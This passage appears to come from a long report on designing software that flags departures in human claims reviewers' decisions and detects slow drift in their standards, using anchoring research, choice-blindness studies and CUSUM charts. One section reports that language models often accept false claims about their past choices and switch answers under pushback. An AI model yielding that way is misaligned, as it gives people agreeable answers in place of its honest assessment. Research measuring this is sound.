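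Constant advice also changed people's own estimates over time. The algorithm never estimated a defendant's risk at zero. People who received no advice estimated zero risk in 10.5 percent of cases, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates learned to imitate it and almost stopped estimating zero, even though they made their first estimate for each defendant before seeing the advice. People who received well-timed advice still estimated zero risk in 11.0 percent of cases.

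Asking reviewers to decide before they see advice therefore keeps their judgments independent only in the short term. After fifty recommendations, a reviewer's unaided decisions may reflect patterns in those recommendations. Showing advice less often reduced this effect in the experiment, and an alert that flags a departure from the reviewer's past judgments without suggesting an answer of its own should reduce it further.

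### Software that criticizes work in progress

In the 1990s, before modern machine learning, engineers built critiquing systems, which follow a user's work and point out apparent errors instead of doing the work for her. One was for blood-bank technologists, who must identify the antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. They work through a panel of test results to rule out possible antibodies, and a mistake at one step can lead to the wrong conclusion.

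In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave four cases to two groups of technologists, one working with the critic and the other without decision support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases.

The researchers included a case that the software was not fully equipped to handle. An ordinary expert system can do harm in such a case, because people often fail to recover from its faulty reasoning. The group with the critic still did better, although the difference was only a trend. Guerlain and colleagues explain that the technologists were doing the analysis themselves, so they had already looked at the evidence when an alert appeared and could judge whether it made sense.

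*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, which the journal put online in 2020, reports the same group's pilot study of 32 technologists, which compared the two roles directly. One version of the software completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked it to. With the other, she did the whole analysis herself while the software monitored and critiqued her work. Technologists made 29 percent more errors with the version that did part of the work for them.

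These are the most encouraging results for the flagging design, because they come from trained professionals on realistic cases. They also suggest why alerts may do less harm than recommendations when the software is wrong. A reviewer who has already assessed a claim herself can compare the software's objection with her own assessment. She would lose this advantage if she skimmed the claim because she expected an alert to catch any mistake.

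Unlike an assistant that flags departures from a reviewer's past judgments, the critic had expert rules for identifying antibodies, so it could correct even a mistake that a technologist had made throughout her career. The studies were also small, and neither compared the critic with software that recommends a final diagnosis.

### What a reviewer gains and risks

None of these studies directly compares alerts about a person's own past decisions with recommendations, so we have to infer the likely tradeoff by combining their results. A hypothetical example illustrates it.

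Suppose the insurance reviewer decides 800 of 1,000 claims correctly. Of her 200 errors, 50 are slips, and the other 150 follow from her usual way of deciding. Suppose also that she reverses half of the decisions that a recommendation contradicts or an alert flags, and can't tell which were wrong. The first set of alerts in the table comes from the earlier example where the assistant flagged only clear cases.

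| Help she receives | Claims decided correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| Recommendations that are right 90% of the time | 850 |
| Recommendations that are right 70% of the time | 750 |
| 40 alerts, 29 of which point to slips | 811 |
| 40 alerts placed at random | 788 |

Good recommendations help a reviewer far more than good alerts do, but bad ones also do far more damage. Forty alerts can spoil at most 40 decisions, while recommendations that are right 70 percent of the time would contradict at least 100 of the reviewer's correct decisions.

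Even if alerts caught all 50 slips and she corrected every one, she would decide only 850 claims correctly, because the policy model has learned the other 150 errors as part of her pattern. A reviewer who could tell good advice from bad would do better with either kind of help. The critiquing studies suggest that telling them apart may be easier for someone who has done the work herself, but she would know the case just as well if she saw a recommendation after making her decision.

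An insurer can measure the accuracy of its recommendations if it has thousands of claims that investigators have confirmed or disproved. If the recommendations are clearly better than its reviewers' own decisions, the insurer loses a lot of accuracy by using alerts alone. Without such records, it can't tell whether its recommendations belong in the second or third row of the table. Alerts are then the more cautious choice, because a poor policy model would affect only the few decisions it flagged.

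## Does seeing one's own past judgment leave the new one independent?

An alert is the more cautious choice only if it leaves the reviewer free to judge the claim again. If it shows that she rejected three earlier burst-pipe claims, those decisions can anchor her as a recommendation would. She may even find them harder to dismiss, because disagreeing with them means disagreeing with herself. The strength of this effect probably varies with how much the alert shows.

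### Four ways to display an alert

At a minimum, the software can simply ask the reviewer to look again. It can also show her similar past cases, either without her decisions or with them, as in the burst-pipe example. Or it can show her the policy model's predicted decision.

| Display | What she learns when she can only approve or reject | What she learns when she sets an amount |
|---|---|---|
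| Bare "look again" | Which decision the model predicted | That her figure is unusual for her |
| Past cases without outcomes | The same, and which files to compare | Which files to compare |
| Past cases with outcomes | The same, and her earlier decisions | Roughly what she would usually say |
| Predicted decision | The prediction and how confident the model is | An exact figure |

When the reviewer can only approve or deny a claim, any alert reveals which answer the assistant predicted. The statement that the assistant proposes no answer is then true of the alert's wording, but not of what she learns from it. It is more accurate to say that the assistant has no opinion of its own about the case and reveals her usual answer only after she has committed to a new one. The original statement is more accurate if she can also refer claims to an investigator, because an alert on an approval that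 doesn't name the predicted answer could then point to either denial or referral.

An insurer could make the alerts less revealing by also asking the reviewer to recheck some decisions that matched the prediction. In the earlier example, the assistant flagged 40 clear cases in 1,000, and 29 of those alerts pointed to slips. If the software added 40 requests that looked the same, about randomly chosen matching decisions, a request would no longer reveal which decision the model predicted. But this would double her interruptions and lower the share that pointed to slips from 72 to about 37 percent.

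Another option is to show her the most similar claim she approved next to the most similar one she rejected, as the chest X-ray tool did with its examples. She would then see an example of each answer and where she usually draws the line between them.

### Seeing one's own past ratings

Most research on these displays comes from work on recommender systems, which use people's ratings to predict what else they will like. Ratings suit the question well because a film has no correct number of stars apart from the person's own opinion, and researchers can easily ask for that opinion twice.

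People compare new things with old ones even when nobody prompts them. In *The Design Space of Opinion Measurement Interfaces*, Nobarany, Oram and colleagues (2012) watched seven people rate films, restaurants and other things online. All seven justified ratings by referring to similar things they knew. One man seemed to have clear criteria for every star level, but he changed his rating of the first film after rating a second.

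The researchers then built a display that showed, next to each level of a ten-star scale, an example of a film the person had already given that many stars. Sixteen people each rated 20 films with this display and with three others, including plain stars, in four sessions about a day apart. Ten of the sixteen liked the display with examples best, and it was as fast to use as plain stars. Some participants reported that seeing their earlier ratings made them care more about accuracy. The one person who preferred plain stars thought each film deserved a rating in its own right.

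Nine participants also ranked the display with examples first for accuracy, but this was their own opinion of how well the ratings represented their taste. Nobody tested whether they would give the same ratings again. In each round, Nobarany and colleagues had people rate with plain stars before using the display with examples, so that seeing their old ratings would not "taint" the plain ones. They evidently expected people's past ratings to influence their new ones.

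Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues (2013), in *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy*, measured how consistently people rated films when given two kinds of help: tags that reminded them what a film was like, and examples of how they had rated other films. The examples made people's ratings more consistent and improved the quality of the data.

This is the best evidence that showing people their past judgments reduces inconsistency, but there are two possible explanations for the greater consistency. The examples may have reminded people what they meant by seven stars, which would make each new rating reflect their opinion better. Or people may have copied the old number.

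Suppose the insurance reviewer estimates the cost of the same repair twice, months apart. As in the earlier example, each estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of $300, and the two errors are unrelated. The second time, an alert shows her the old figure, E₁, and she moves her new estimate, E₂, a share w of the way toward it:

final estimate = (1 − w)·E₂ + w·E₁

The gap between her old and final estimates shrinks in proportion to 1 − w. The noise in her final estimate is

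noise = $300 × √((1 − w)² + w²)

| How far she moves toward the old figure | Typical gap between the two estimates | Noise in the final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $424 | $300 |
| A quarter of the way | $318 | $237 |
| Halfway | $212 | $212 |
| Three quarters of the way | $106 | $237 |
| All the way | $0 | $300 |

When a reviewer moves her new estimate halfway toward her old one, she averages two independent estimates, so some of the random error cancels out. If she moves further, she becomes more consistent but less accurate. If she copies the old figure, she is perfectly consistent, but her estimate is as noisy as it was before she moved. Her bias stays the same however far she moves. When the old case is only similar to the new one, the old figure also reflects the differences between them, so she should give it less weight.

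An insurer that looked only at the gap between estimates would rate the reviewer who copies as the best. The experiments with past ratings have the same weakness, because consistency alone doesn't show whether seeing a past rating served as a reminder or pulled the new rating toward the old one.

An experiment on investment choices was more like a departure alert. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They then showed each student their own choices that contradicted each other under standard axioms of rational choice, and let the student reconsider. On average, the new choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms.

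Benjamin and colleagues treat the reconsidered choices as a better measure of what people really want. That is reasonable if the students recognized mistakes, but some may have just wanted to look consistent. The students' choices were also all hypothetical and still open to revision, whereas the insurance reviewer settled her old claims long ago. She can usually resolve a contradiction only by making the new decision match the old ones, even if the old ones were wrong.

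### Seeing a prediction of one's own rating

The evidence is clearest against the fourth display, which shows the policy model's prediction. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) studied users of the film site MovieLens, which shows people a prediction of how they will rate a film. Users' ratings moved toward the prediction whether or not it was accurate. According to lecture slides from the University of Michigan, people who rated a film a second time were consistent about 60 percent of the time, and more often when they saw an accurate prediction. That increase alone doesn't show that the display helped people express their opinions, because the response to inaccurate predictions suggests that at least part of it was anchoring.

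Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, measured the pull more precisely. Participants rated jokes, and a recommender system used those ratings to predict how they would rate others. The researchers then showed each person some accurate predictions, some raised by one star and some lowered by one star. They also included jokes with no prediction shown. People's ratings of these jokes differed from the hidden predictions by an average of 0.005 stars, so the system had no general tendency to predict too high or too low.

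The false predictions shifted people's ratings both up and down. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying a prediction, and with every one, people gave higher ratings after a raised prediction than after a lowered one. The difference was largest, 0.80 stars, when the display gave a precise number, and smallest, 0.45 stars, when it had only two possible values. The raised and lowered predictions were two stars apart, so the difference in ratings was between 22 and 40 percent of the difference in predictions.

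A claims assistant would show two-value predictions to a reviewer who can only approve or reject. These predictions were the weakest anchor in the experiment, but they still moved ratings by almost half a star.

A second study varied how people entered their ratings. Ratings given after high and low predictions differed by an average of about 0.75 stars when the prediction and the rating had the same format (both numbers or both graphics), and by about 0.52 stars when the formats differed. If the insurance reviewer enters her estimates in dollars, an alert should therefore avoid naming a dollar figure, though this would reduce the alert's influence without removing it.

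These experiments probably overstate the risk for a departure-flagging assistant. People saw the prediction before they gave a rating, whereas the reviewer decides before the alert appears. A damage claim also matters more than a joke, and she can check it against photographs and receipts. However, the predictions that shifted people's ratings were off by a whole star, and people had little chance of noticing because the system's ordinary predictions were wrong by an average of 0.68 stars. A reviewer would have the same difficulty noticing errors from a policy model that is usually only roughly right.

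### Repeating past choices without a reminder

People become more consistent with practice even if nobody shows them their earlier answers. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) paid volunteers to choose between gambles and never told them how the gambles turned out. In one experiment, they analyzed 155 people's choices on 47 pairs of gambles that each person saw four times. In another, 28 people saw 72 pairs twelve times over three days. A person's choices on any two viewings of the same pair matched 80.7 percent of the time in the first experiment and 76.0 percent in the second.

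Matches became more frequent as the experiments went on, but the choices did not improve. In the first experiment, the rate at which people picked the gamble with the higher average payout fell by 1.7 percentage points per round, and in the second it showed no clear change. There was also no reliable improvement on a measure that allowed for each person's attitude to risk, since a cautious person may sensibly accept a lower average payout for less risk. People seemed to settle on simple rules, such as avoiding the gamble with the worst possible loss.

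In *Repetitive strain*, a Warwick Business School article for business readers, Tim Mullett warns managers of a "consistency trap", in which they renew the same contracts and choose the same suppliers because they did so before, but believe they have weighed the alternatives. He advises them to imagine how an outsider would judge the way they decided.

The advice is sensible, but it goes beyond the experiments. The volunteers were not managers, and the results do not show that they repeated choices in order to be consistent. They may have found a rule they liked and become better at applying it. Spicer and colleagues also suggest fatigue as a possible cause, since tired people may fall back on simple rules.

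Still, the warning applies to the assistant, because it interrupts a reviewer only when she breaks a habit. The wording of the alert could make this better or worse. If she has to explain why she departed from her usual practice, only departures need a justification. Requiring her to name the fact in the file that decided the claim would instead apply the same test to an old habit and a new judgment, which is closer to Mullett's outside view.

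### Accepting a decision one never made

All of this assumes that the past decisions in the alert are the reviewer's own. If one is not, she may not notice. People often accept, and even defend, choices they did not make, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and asked for the reasons behind the choice. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wenbin Wu, 2026), and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. People noticed more of the changes to their stated moral and political attitudes, between a third and a half.

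Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people doing a common task in training language models, choosing the better of two AI responses. Each person judged 20 pairs. For four of them, Wu used the next page to show the person the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain the choice. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

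One participant preferred an answer that explained how Lucifer became associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

In 21 percent of the swaps, people's reasons described the response that Wu had substituted. In about 35 percent, their reasons fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they may have remembered it without noticing the change, or noticed the change and said nothing. In most of the rest, the reasons were too vague to classify. The page showed only one response and people couldn't look back at the pair, which probably made the swaps harder to notice.

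These participants had made their choices moments earlier. The insurance reviewer may see an alert about a claim from fourteen months ago, one of thousands, so she would probably be even less able to spot a mistake in the record. Including her notes on the claim in the alert would help. A false record could also influence more than one decision. Wu cites experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers about politics changed how they intended to vote.

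When the reviewer is an AI model, whether it accepts a false account of its past judgment depends on how much of its earlier text it can still see. Wu had fifteen language models choose between responses, then calmly told them they had made the opposite choice. With their original reasoning still in the conversation, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. When the conversation contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, though six models still caught nearly every false claim.

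Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but called the other response much better and urged the model to reconsider, the typical model switched 91 percent of the time. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may switch less often. But an alert that an AI reviewer reads as criticism could work almost like an instruction to change the decision.

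### What the record has to contain

Errors can enter a record without anyone intending to deceive. A colleague may use the reviewer's login, a manager may overturn a decision without leaving a note, or the software may attach the wrong file. Because of choice blindness, the insurer cannot rely on the reviewer to object when a record is wrong. Each past case in an alert should link to the complete file as she saw it, with the date, her notes and the name of whoever made the decision. She also needs a way to dispute an entry, and someone else should check a sample of entries against the original files.

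Testing the policy model would be a poor substitute for these checks. Wu also trained models to predict which of two AI responses people prefer, after reversing some of the human choices in the training data. Reversing 10 percent of them at random lowered one model's accuracy on intact test data by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by 4.5. The gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected responses shrank much more, halving when about 16 percent of the choices were reversed. A larger model lost half of its gap at about 33 percent.

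A departure-flagging assistant depends on that kind of confidence because it raises an alert only when its prediction is far from even odds. If the record is unreliable, the alerts could therefore stop even though the model's accuracy barely changes.

The alerts can also distort the record of the reviewer's judgments. Adomavicius and colleagues warn that ratings influenced by a recommender system's predictions contaminate the data the system learns from next. Suppose the reviewer initially rejects 90 percent of claims of a certain kind. The assistant flags every approval, and she reverses half of them, so 95 percent of her final decisions are rejections. A model trained on those decisions would rate approvals as more out of character than before, although her judgment has not changed. Developers can reduce this problem by training the model on her first decisions, which the assistant already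 logs, but they cannot remove it entirely if she starts to anticipate the alerts.

### Measuring whether independence survives

An insurer can mix old claims back into a reviewer's queue to test how much she depends on the display, as well as how accurate a policy model could be. It would change the names and dates and show her neither an alert nor her earlier decision. If her answers match her old ones only when the old ones are visible, she is probably copying. The gamble experiments suggest two precautions. Agreement was higher when repeats were close together, so the interval between a claim and its repeat should be long and always about the same. Consistency also rises with practice, so the insurer should compare her with reviewers who have no assistant before crediting the alerts with any improvement.

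Blind repeats do not show how much an alert influenced her. To measure this, the software can withhold a random half of its alerts, as Adomavicius and colleagues did when they left the prediction off some jokes. At two potential alerts a day, it would have shown about 100 and withheld about 100 after 100 working days. If she reversed 50 of the decisions with an alert and 5 of those without one, the alerts would have raised her reversal rate by 45 percentage points, give or take about 11.

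Randomly withholding alerts does not show how expecting them affects a reviewer. A reviewer who dislikes being questioned may start making safer first decisions on every claim, including those where the software would not raise an alert. To detect this, the insurer would have to switch the assistant off for some reviewers, or for months at a time, and compare how often first decisions depart from the policy model's predictions with and without it.

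Even a large influence may be a good one. To find out, the insurer needs outside reviewers to judge the flagged claims without seeing her decisions, her record or the alerts. If her final decisions agree with theirs more often than her first decisions did, the second look probably helped. If she has become more consistent but agrees with them no more than before, she may only be repeating her past judgments. Because outside reviewers have their own standards, the change in agreement is more informative than the rate of agreement itself.

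The assistant's log alone could not settle this question, because a careless reviewer and a careful one could reverse almost the same share of flagged decisions. Suppose that 72 percent of the flagged decisions are slips, as in the example with clear cases. A reviewer who flipped a coin after each alert would reverse half of the flagged decisions and end up with 50 percent of the claims right. A careful reviewer who corrected 70 percent of the slips and wrongly reversed 5 percent of the sound decisions would reverse 52 percent of the flagged decisions and end up with 77 percent of the claims right.

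## How can the assistant detect slow drift in a reviewer's standards?

To detect slow drift, the assistant has to add up many small differences between a reviewer's decisions and the predictions of a policy model built from her decisions before the drift began. A departure alert compares one decision with her usual pattern, so it can't show that the pattern is changing. If the insurance reviewer gradually becomes more lenient, no single approval looks out of character, yet by December she approves claims she would have rejected in January.

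### Why single-case alerts miss drift

Suppose the constant in the insurance reviewer's logistic regression, described earlier, falls by 0.05 a month while the weights stay the same.

| Type of claim | Chance of approval at the start | Chance of approval a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Large claim with photographs | 45% | 60% |
| Large claim without photographs | 6% | 10% |

Most of the change in the reviewer's decisions occurs in close calls, where the assistant raises no alert. Among claims without photographs, it flags ten approvals per hundred claims instead of six, and the reviewer could easily take the extra four for ordinary slips.

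Retraining the model on recent decisions hides the drift almost completely. If developers refit it every month on the previous three months of decisions, those decisions are on average two months older than the ones it predicts. Her chance of approving a close claim rises by only about 2.5 percentage points in two months, so the gap between the model's predictions and her decisions stays near that size all year and never reaches the full 15 points.

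### Fixed and updated reference periods

Developers can instead keep the reference period fixed. They train the model once, for example on the reviewer's decisions from 2025, and compare all later decisions with it, so drift appears as a growing gap. Similarly, hospitals that monitor surgeons establish the model of each patient's risk before monitoring starts, according to the paper *Debate*.

However, a fixed model becomes outdated. It has no information about a new type of policy or a new company rule, so it counts every decision that follows the new rule as a departure. An updated model predicts her current decisions better, so it raises fewer false alerts about single cases.

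An updated record is the right choice when the aim is to adapt to a person rather than check her. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that sends each case either to a machine or to a human expert. It tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and can send her fewer cases when her accuracy falls. It uses only her current reliability, so it keeps no earlier standard for comparison. It also deals with changes over hours. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing normal mammograms fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. An insurer should compare whole weeks so it doesn't mistake tiredness at certain hours for drift.

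The assistant can use an updated model to flag slips and a fixed model to detect drift. Running both on the same claims also directly measures the change. If the fixed model predicts that the reviewer would approve 62 percent of this week's claims and the updated model predicts 66 percent, her predicted approval rate for those claims has risen by four percentage points.

When the insurer deliberately changes a rule, developers have to start a new reference period for the affected claims. If they do this too often, the reference period is no longer fixed in practice. Someone other than the reviewer should approve each restart, and the insurer should keep the old model so it can still measure the total change.

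### Adding up small differences

Each week, the assistant adds up the fixed model's approval probabilities for the claims she decided. The total is the number of approvals her old standards would predict. It subtracts this from the actual number and divides by the standard deviation expected from chance:

x_t = (actual approvals − Σp) / √Σp(1 − p)

Suppose the reviewer decides 250 claims in a week. The model gives 150 of them a 90 percent chance of approval and the other 100 a 20 percent chance. It therefore predicts 135 + 20 = 155 approvals, with a standard deviation of √(13.5 + 16), or about 5.4. If she approves 160, x is (160 − 155)/5.4, or about 0.9.

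One such week could easily be chance, but many in a row could not. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

The total starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance k each week keeps small random differences from building up. The total can't fall below zero, so an unusually strict spring does not cancel out a lenient autumn. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the usual value of k as half the shift the user wants to detect quickly. A second total, with the sign of x reversed, detects growing strictness.

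With k = 0.5 and an alarm above 4, a steady shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the total each week. The total reaches 4.0 in week 8 and triggers the alarm in week 9, at 4.5. By then she has approved about 49 more claims than predicted, out of 2,250.

Real weeks vary around that average. SAS, a statistical software company, publishes tables of how long such a chart takes to raise an alarm. For these settings and a chart that looks only for leniency, the averages are:

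| True shift, in standard deviations | Extra approvals per 250 claims | Average weeks until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 335 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 3.3 |

The first row shows the false-alarm rate, about one every six and a half years. If the chart is set to detect both leniency and strictness, the average time between false alarms falls to 168 weeks, or a little over three years. An insurer could instead judge each week separately and raise an alarm whenever x exceeds 2.75. This method would have the same false-alarm rate as the one-sided chart, but would take 25 weeks on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, three times as long as the chart.

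At one false alarm per reviewer every three years, an insurer with 200 reviewers would get more than one a week. Raising the alarm level from 4 to 6 would reduce this to about one every six weeks, but would increase the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 8.4 to 12.4 weeks.

The table also assumes that the shift happens all at once. Suppose her standards instead loosen by 0.05 standard deviations each week. If we ignore chance variation, the chart with an alarm level of 4 raises the alarm in week 23, when the shift has reached 1.15 standard deviations.

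The method depends on the fixed model's predictions being accurate on average. If the model underestimates the reviewer's approval rate by one percentage point from the start, the error appears on the chart as a shift of about half a standard deviation and triggers a false alarm after about 27 weeks. Developers should set aside some decisions from the reference period and check the predicted approval rate against them before monitoring begins.

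The closest existing use is in surgery. In *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) compare a surgeon's results with those expected from the patients' risks. They want surgeons themselves to understand the chart, and they note that a simple running difference between observed and expected results requires no statistical expertise. A reviewer would also understand "49 more approvals than your 2025 decisions predict" more easily than "S = 4.5". However, *Debate* cites a comparison in which a more complex score, based on how likely each result would be under normal and under worsened performance, did better in most situations.

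### When the claims change and the reviewer does not

A change in the mix of cases can look like drift. Suppose a storm brings in many straightforward claims, and in one week 200 of her 250 claims have a 90 percent chance of approval and the other 50 have a 20 percent chance. Her approval rate would rise from 62 to 76 percent with no change in her standards. An insurer that tracked only the approval rate would suspect her of leniency, but the CUSUM chart would not signal drift because the predicted rate would rise too.

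The correction works only for facts the model uses. Suppose plumbers start including moisture readings with some burst-pipe claims, but the policy model does not use these readings. Each week, 20 claims that the model gives a 20 percent chance of approval now include a reading, and she approves 60 percent of them. That is eight more approvals a week than the model predicts, a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations, and the chart would raise an alarm after about five weeks. Her standards have not changed, since she would have accepted the same evidence a year earlier.

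Even a change in recorded facts can affect a chart's false-alarm rate. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* proposes a way to study this effect in surgery, where researchers had mostly relied on one set of cardiac patients. An insurer could test its chart settings by simulating a year of claims with different mixes of cases.

An insurer can check whether a claims reviewer's standards have changed, or the claims themselves have, by having her decide some old claims again and having a colleague decide some of the same new claims. She should not see her earlier decisions, and neither reviewer should see the other's decisions on the new claims.

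| What has changed | Approvals compared with prediction | Her answers to old claims | Gap between her and a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her standards | Shift | Shift | Changes |
| The claims, in ways the model can't see | Shift | Stay the same | Usually stays the same |
| The standards of all reviewers | Shift | Shift | Stays the same |
| Only the colleague's standards | Stay the same | Stay the same | Changes |

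### Repeating old cases

An insurer can check for drift by putting claims a reviewer has already decided back in her queue with the identifying details changed. She will change some answers by chance, so the insurer should compare the number of changes in each direction. If 12 old rejections become approvals and 11 old approvals become rejections, she is inconsistent but has not drifted. If the numbers are 20 and 3, she has probably become more lenient.

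*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used this check on two people who labeled rhetorical contrasts in research papers. Each saw 80 hidden repeats. The first annotator kept 61 labels, and changed three to "annoying" and four away from it, which gives no sign of drift. The second kept 67, and changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. That annotator also used "annoying" for 5.6 percent of the items from 2026 papers in one batch and 10.0 percent in a batch labeled on different days. If the annotator's standards had really shifted by that much, only three or four more of the 80 repeats would have changed, so the check was too small to rule out such a shift.

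The best control cases are close calls. For the reviewer whose constant drifted for a year, the approval rate rose by 15 points on close claims and only 4 points on clear ones. The insurer would need about 90 repeats of close claims, or 320 of clear ones, for the shift to be twice its standard error. At five repeats a week, 90 would take more than four months, so the CUSUM chart is better for noticing a shift. A concentrated batch of repeats can help explain it.

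*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) describes the use of a control case to check whether an AI system had improved. The team asked 63 researchers to rate seven research ideas in each of two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave, six ideas came from the AI system. The seventh was written by a person and was the same in both waves, though participants did not know that an idea would return. After the first wave, the team tuned an AI evaluator to the participants' ratings and used it to select the AI ideas for the second.

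The newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the unchanged control idea gained 0.44 points. When the team subtracted each researcher's change on the control idea, the AI ideas' gain became a difference of −0.16 points.

The paper's title overstates the evidence. The control idea's gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so the researchers may not have become more lenient. The 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. The experiment shows that a comparison without a control can be misleading, but not whether the new ideas were better. People may also rate an idea more highly because they have seen it before.

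The assistant can learn very little about one person from a single control idea. Ratings of the same idea varied so much that Zhang and colleagues would count a change in one person's view as real only if it exceeded about 4.4 points. With that much variation, the assistant would need about 100 control cases to detect a shift of 0.44 points in one reviewer.

The study found no significant change in how much weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. If this holds for other reviewers, drift mainly changes how generous they are overall, which is easy to see on an approval-rate chart. The chart might not show that a reviewer has started to care less about photographs and more about claims history, because her overall approval rate could stay the same.

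Control cases also work when the reviewer is an AI model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied language models that score other models' answers. When scores fall, a company can't tell whether its product got worse or the scoring model changed. Li kept a fixed set of answers with human scores and had the current scoring model rate them again at regular intervals. These answers stay the same when the product changes, so a shift in their scores must come from the scoring model.

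Detection improved greatly with more repeats. In one test, a newer, slightly more lenient model replaced the old one. The system detected the change in only 7 percent of runs when it had 50 control answers and one repeat for every 20 items. With 200 control answers and one repeat for every five items, it detected the change in every run on one dataset and in 83 percent of runs on another. On the first dataset, detection typically took about 100 repeats.

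Li also compared ways of analyzing the repeats. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs where nothing had changed. A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time it is run, so the overall chance grows with every test. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test, which is closely related to the CUSUM, kept false alarms low but detected the slightly more lenient model in only 8 percent of runs on one dataset and 40 percent on the other.

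The best method, called an e-process, works like a series of bets, at fair odds, that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the winnings are unlikely ever to grow large, however often someone checks them. The method raised false alarms in 3 percent of runs and detected the more lenient model in 97 and 83 percent. An insurer with many repeats may therefore do better with an e-process than with the simple chart, though the e-process result is harder to explain to a reviewer.

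### Having two people review the same cases

Control cases are impractical if people remember them. Double review avoids this problem, but it needs a second person and measures only differences between the two reviewers. An October 2026 study of an AI agent that conducts job interviews shows both the strengths and the limits of double review (Zhang and Esposito, *Reliability of AI Agents*).

Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. Reviewer A scored part of every batch, and Reviewer B joined in late May. On a combined score for the same batches, B was stricter by 0.79 standard deviations, which hid an improvement in the agent. The unadjusted scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the differences between reviewers, the monthly rise was 0.102. The change in who did the scoring was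 enough to cause this, even if neither reviewer's standards drifted.

The difference in strictness between the reviewers varied by type of item. B scored the agent's response delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but its conversation structure only 0.13 lower. They disagreed most on matters of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, and agreed more on whether an event such as frozen video had occurred. But B was more lenient than A on the most serious problems, flagging critical failures in 2 percent of interviews, compared with A's 5 percent.

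An insurer should run separate charts for different types of claims, because a reviewer who becomes more lenient about water damage and stricter about theft could still have the same overall approval rate. But nine two-sided charts with the earlier settings would together raise a false alarm about every 19 weeks, and each would take longer to detect a given change because it covers fewer claims.

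The gap between the two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the batches they shared, with no clear trend, which is evidence against a large drift by only one of them. But if both had become more lenient together, their scores would have risen just as if the agent had improved. Zhang and Esposito say their data cannot distinguish these possibilities. Rescoring a sample of March recordings in August could have done so.

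The mix of interviews also changed. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17 to 27 percent between March and May, and the share of applicants who came through referrals fell over the summer. The recordings did not include job type or referral source, so the researchers could not adjust each score for them. But they found that support tickets about interviews had fallen by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This is evidence that the improvement was real, because the number of tickets does not depend on the reviewers' standards.

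Exam raters have had the same problem for much longer. Zhang and Esposito cite Congdon and McQueen (2000) and Myford and Wolfe (2009) as finding that raters differ in severity and that each rater's severity can drift. An insurer should expect some drift even among trained reviewers who apply written rules.

### Standards that change when problems become rare

A change in the mix of cases can also cause real drift. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones less common for some participants. Those participants began calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while participants who saw a steady share of blue dots did not.

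The same happened with more complex judgments. In one experiment, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject ambiguous ones they would have allowed earlier. If an insurer succeeds in deterring fraud, its reviewers may begin to see fraud in ordinary claims.

Asking reviewers to be consistent may not help. In the dot experiments, the effect remained when Levari and colleagues warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to keep their standard constant, or paid them for doing so. The effect reversed when blue dots became more common. But these shifts occurred within a single session, so the experiments don't show whether they would last for months.

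Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, reduced the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent. Without feedback, the 51 participants in the analysis began to call more dots blue, as before. When told after each answer whether it was correct, they called fewer dots blue and missed more of the dots that were actually blue. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had just done the task with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped.

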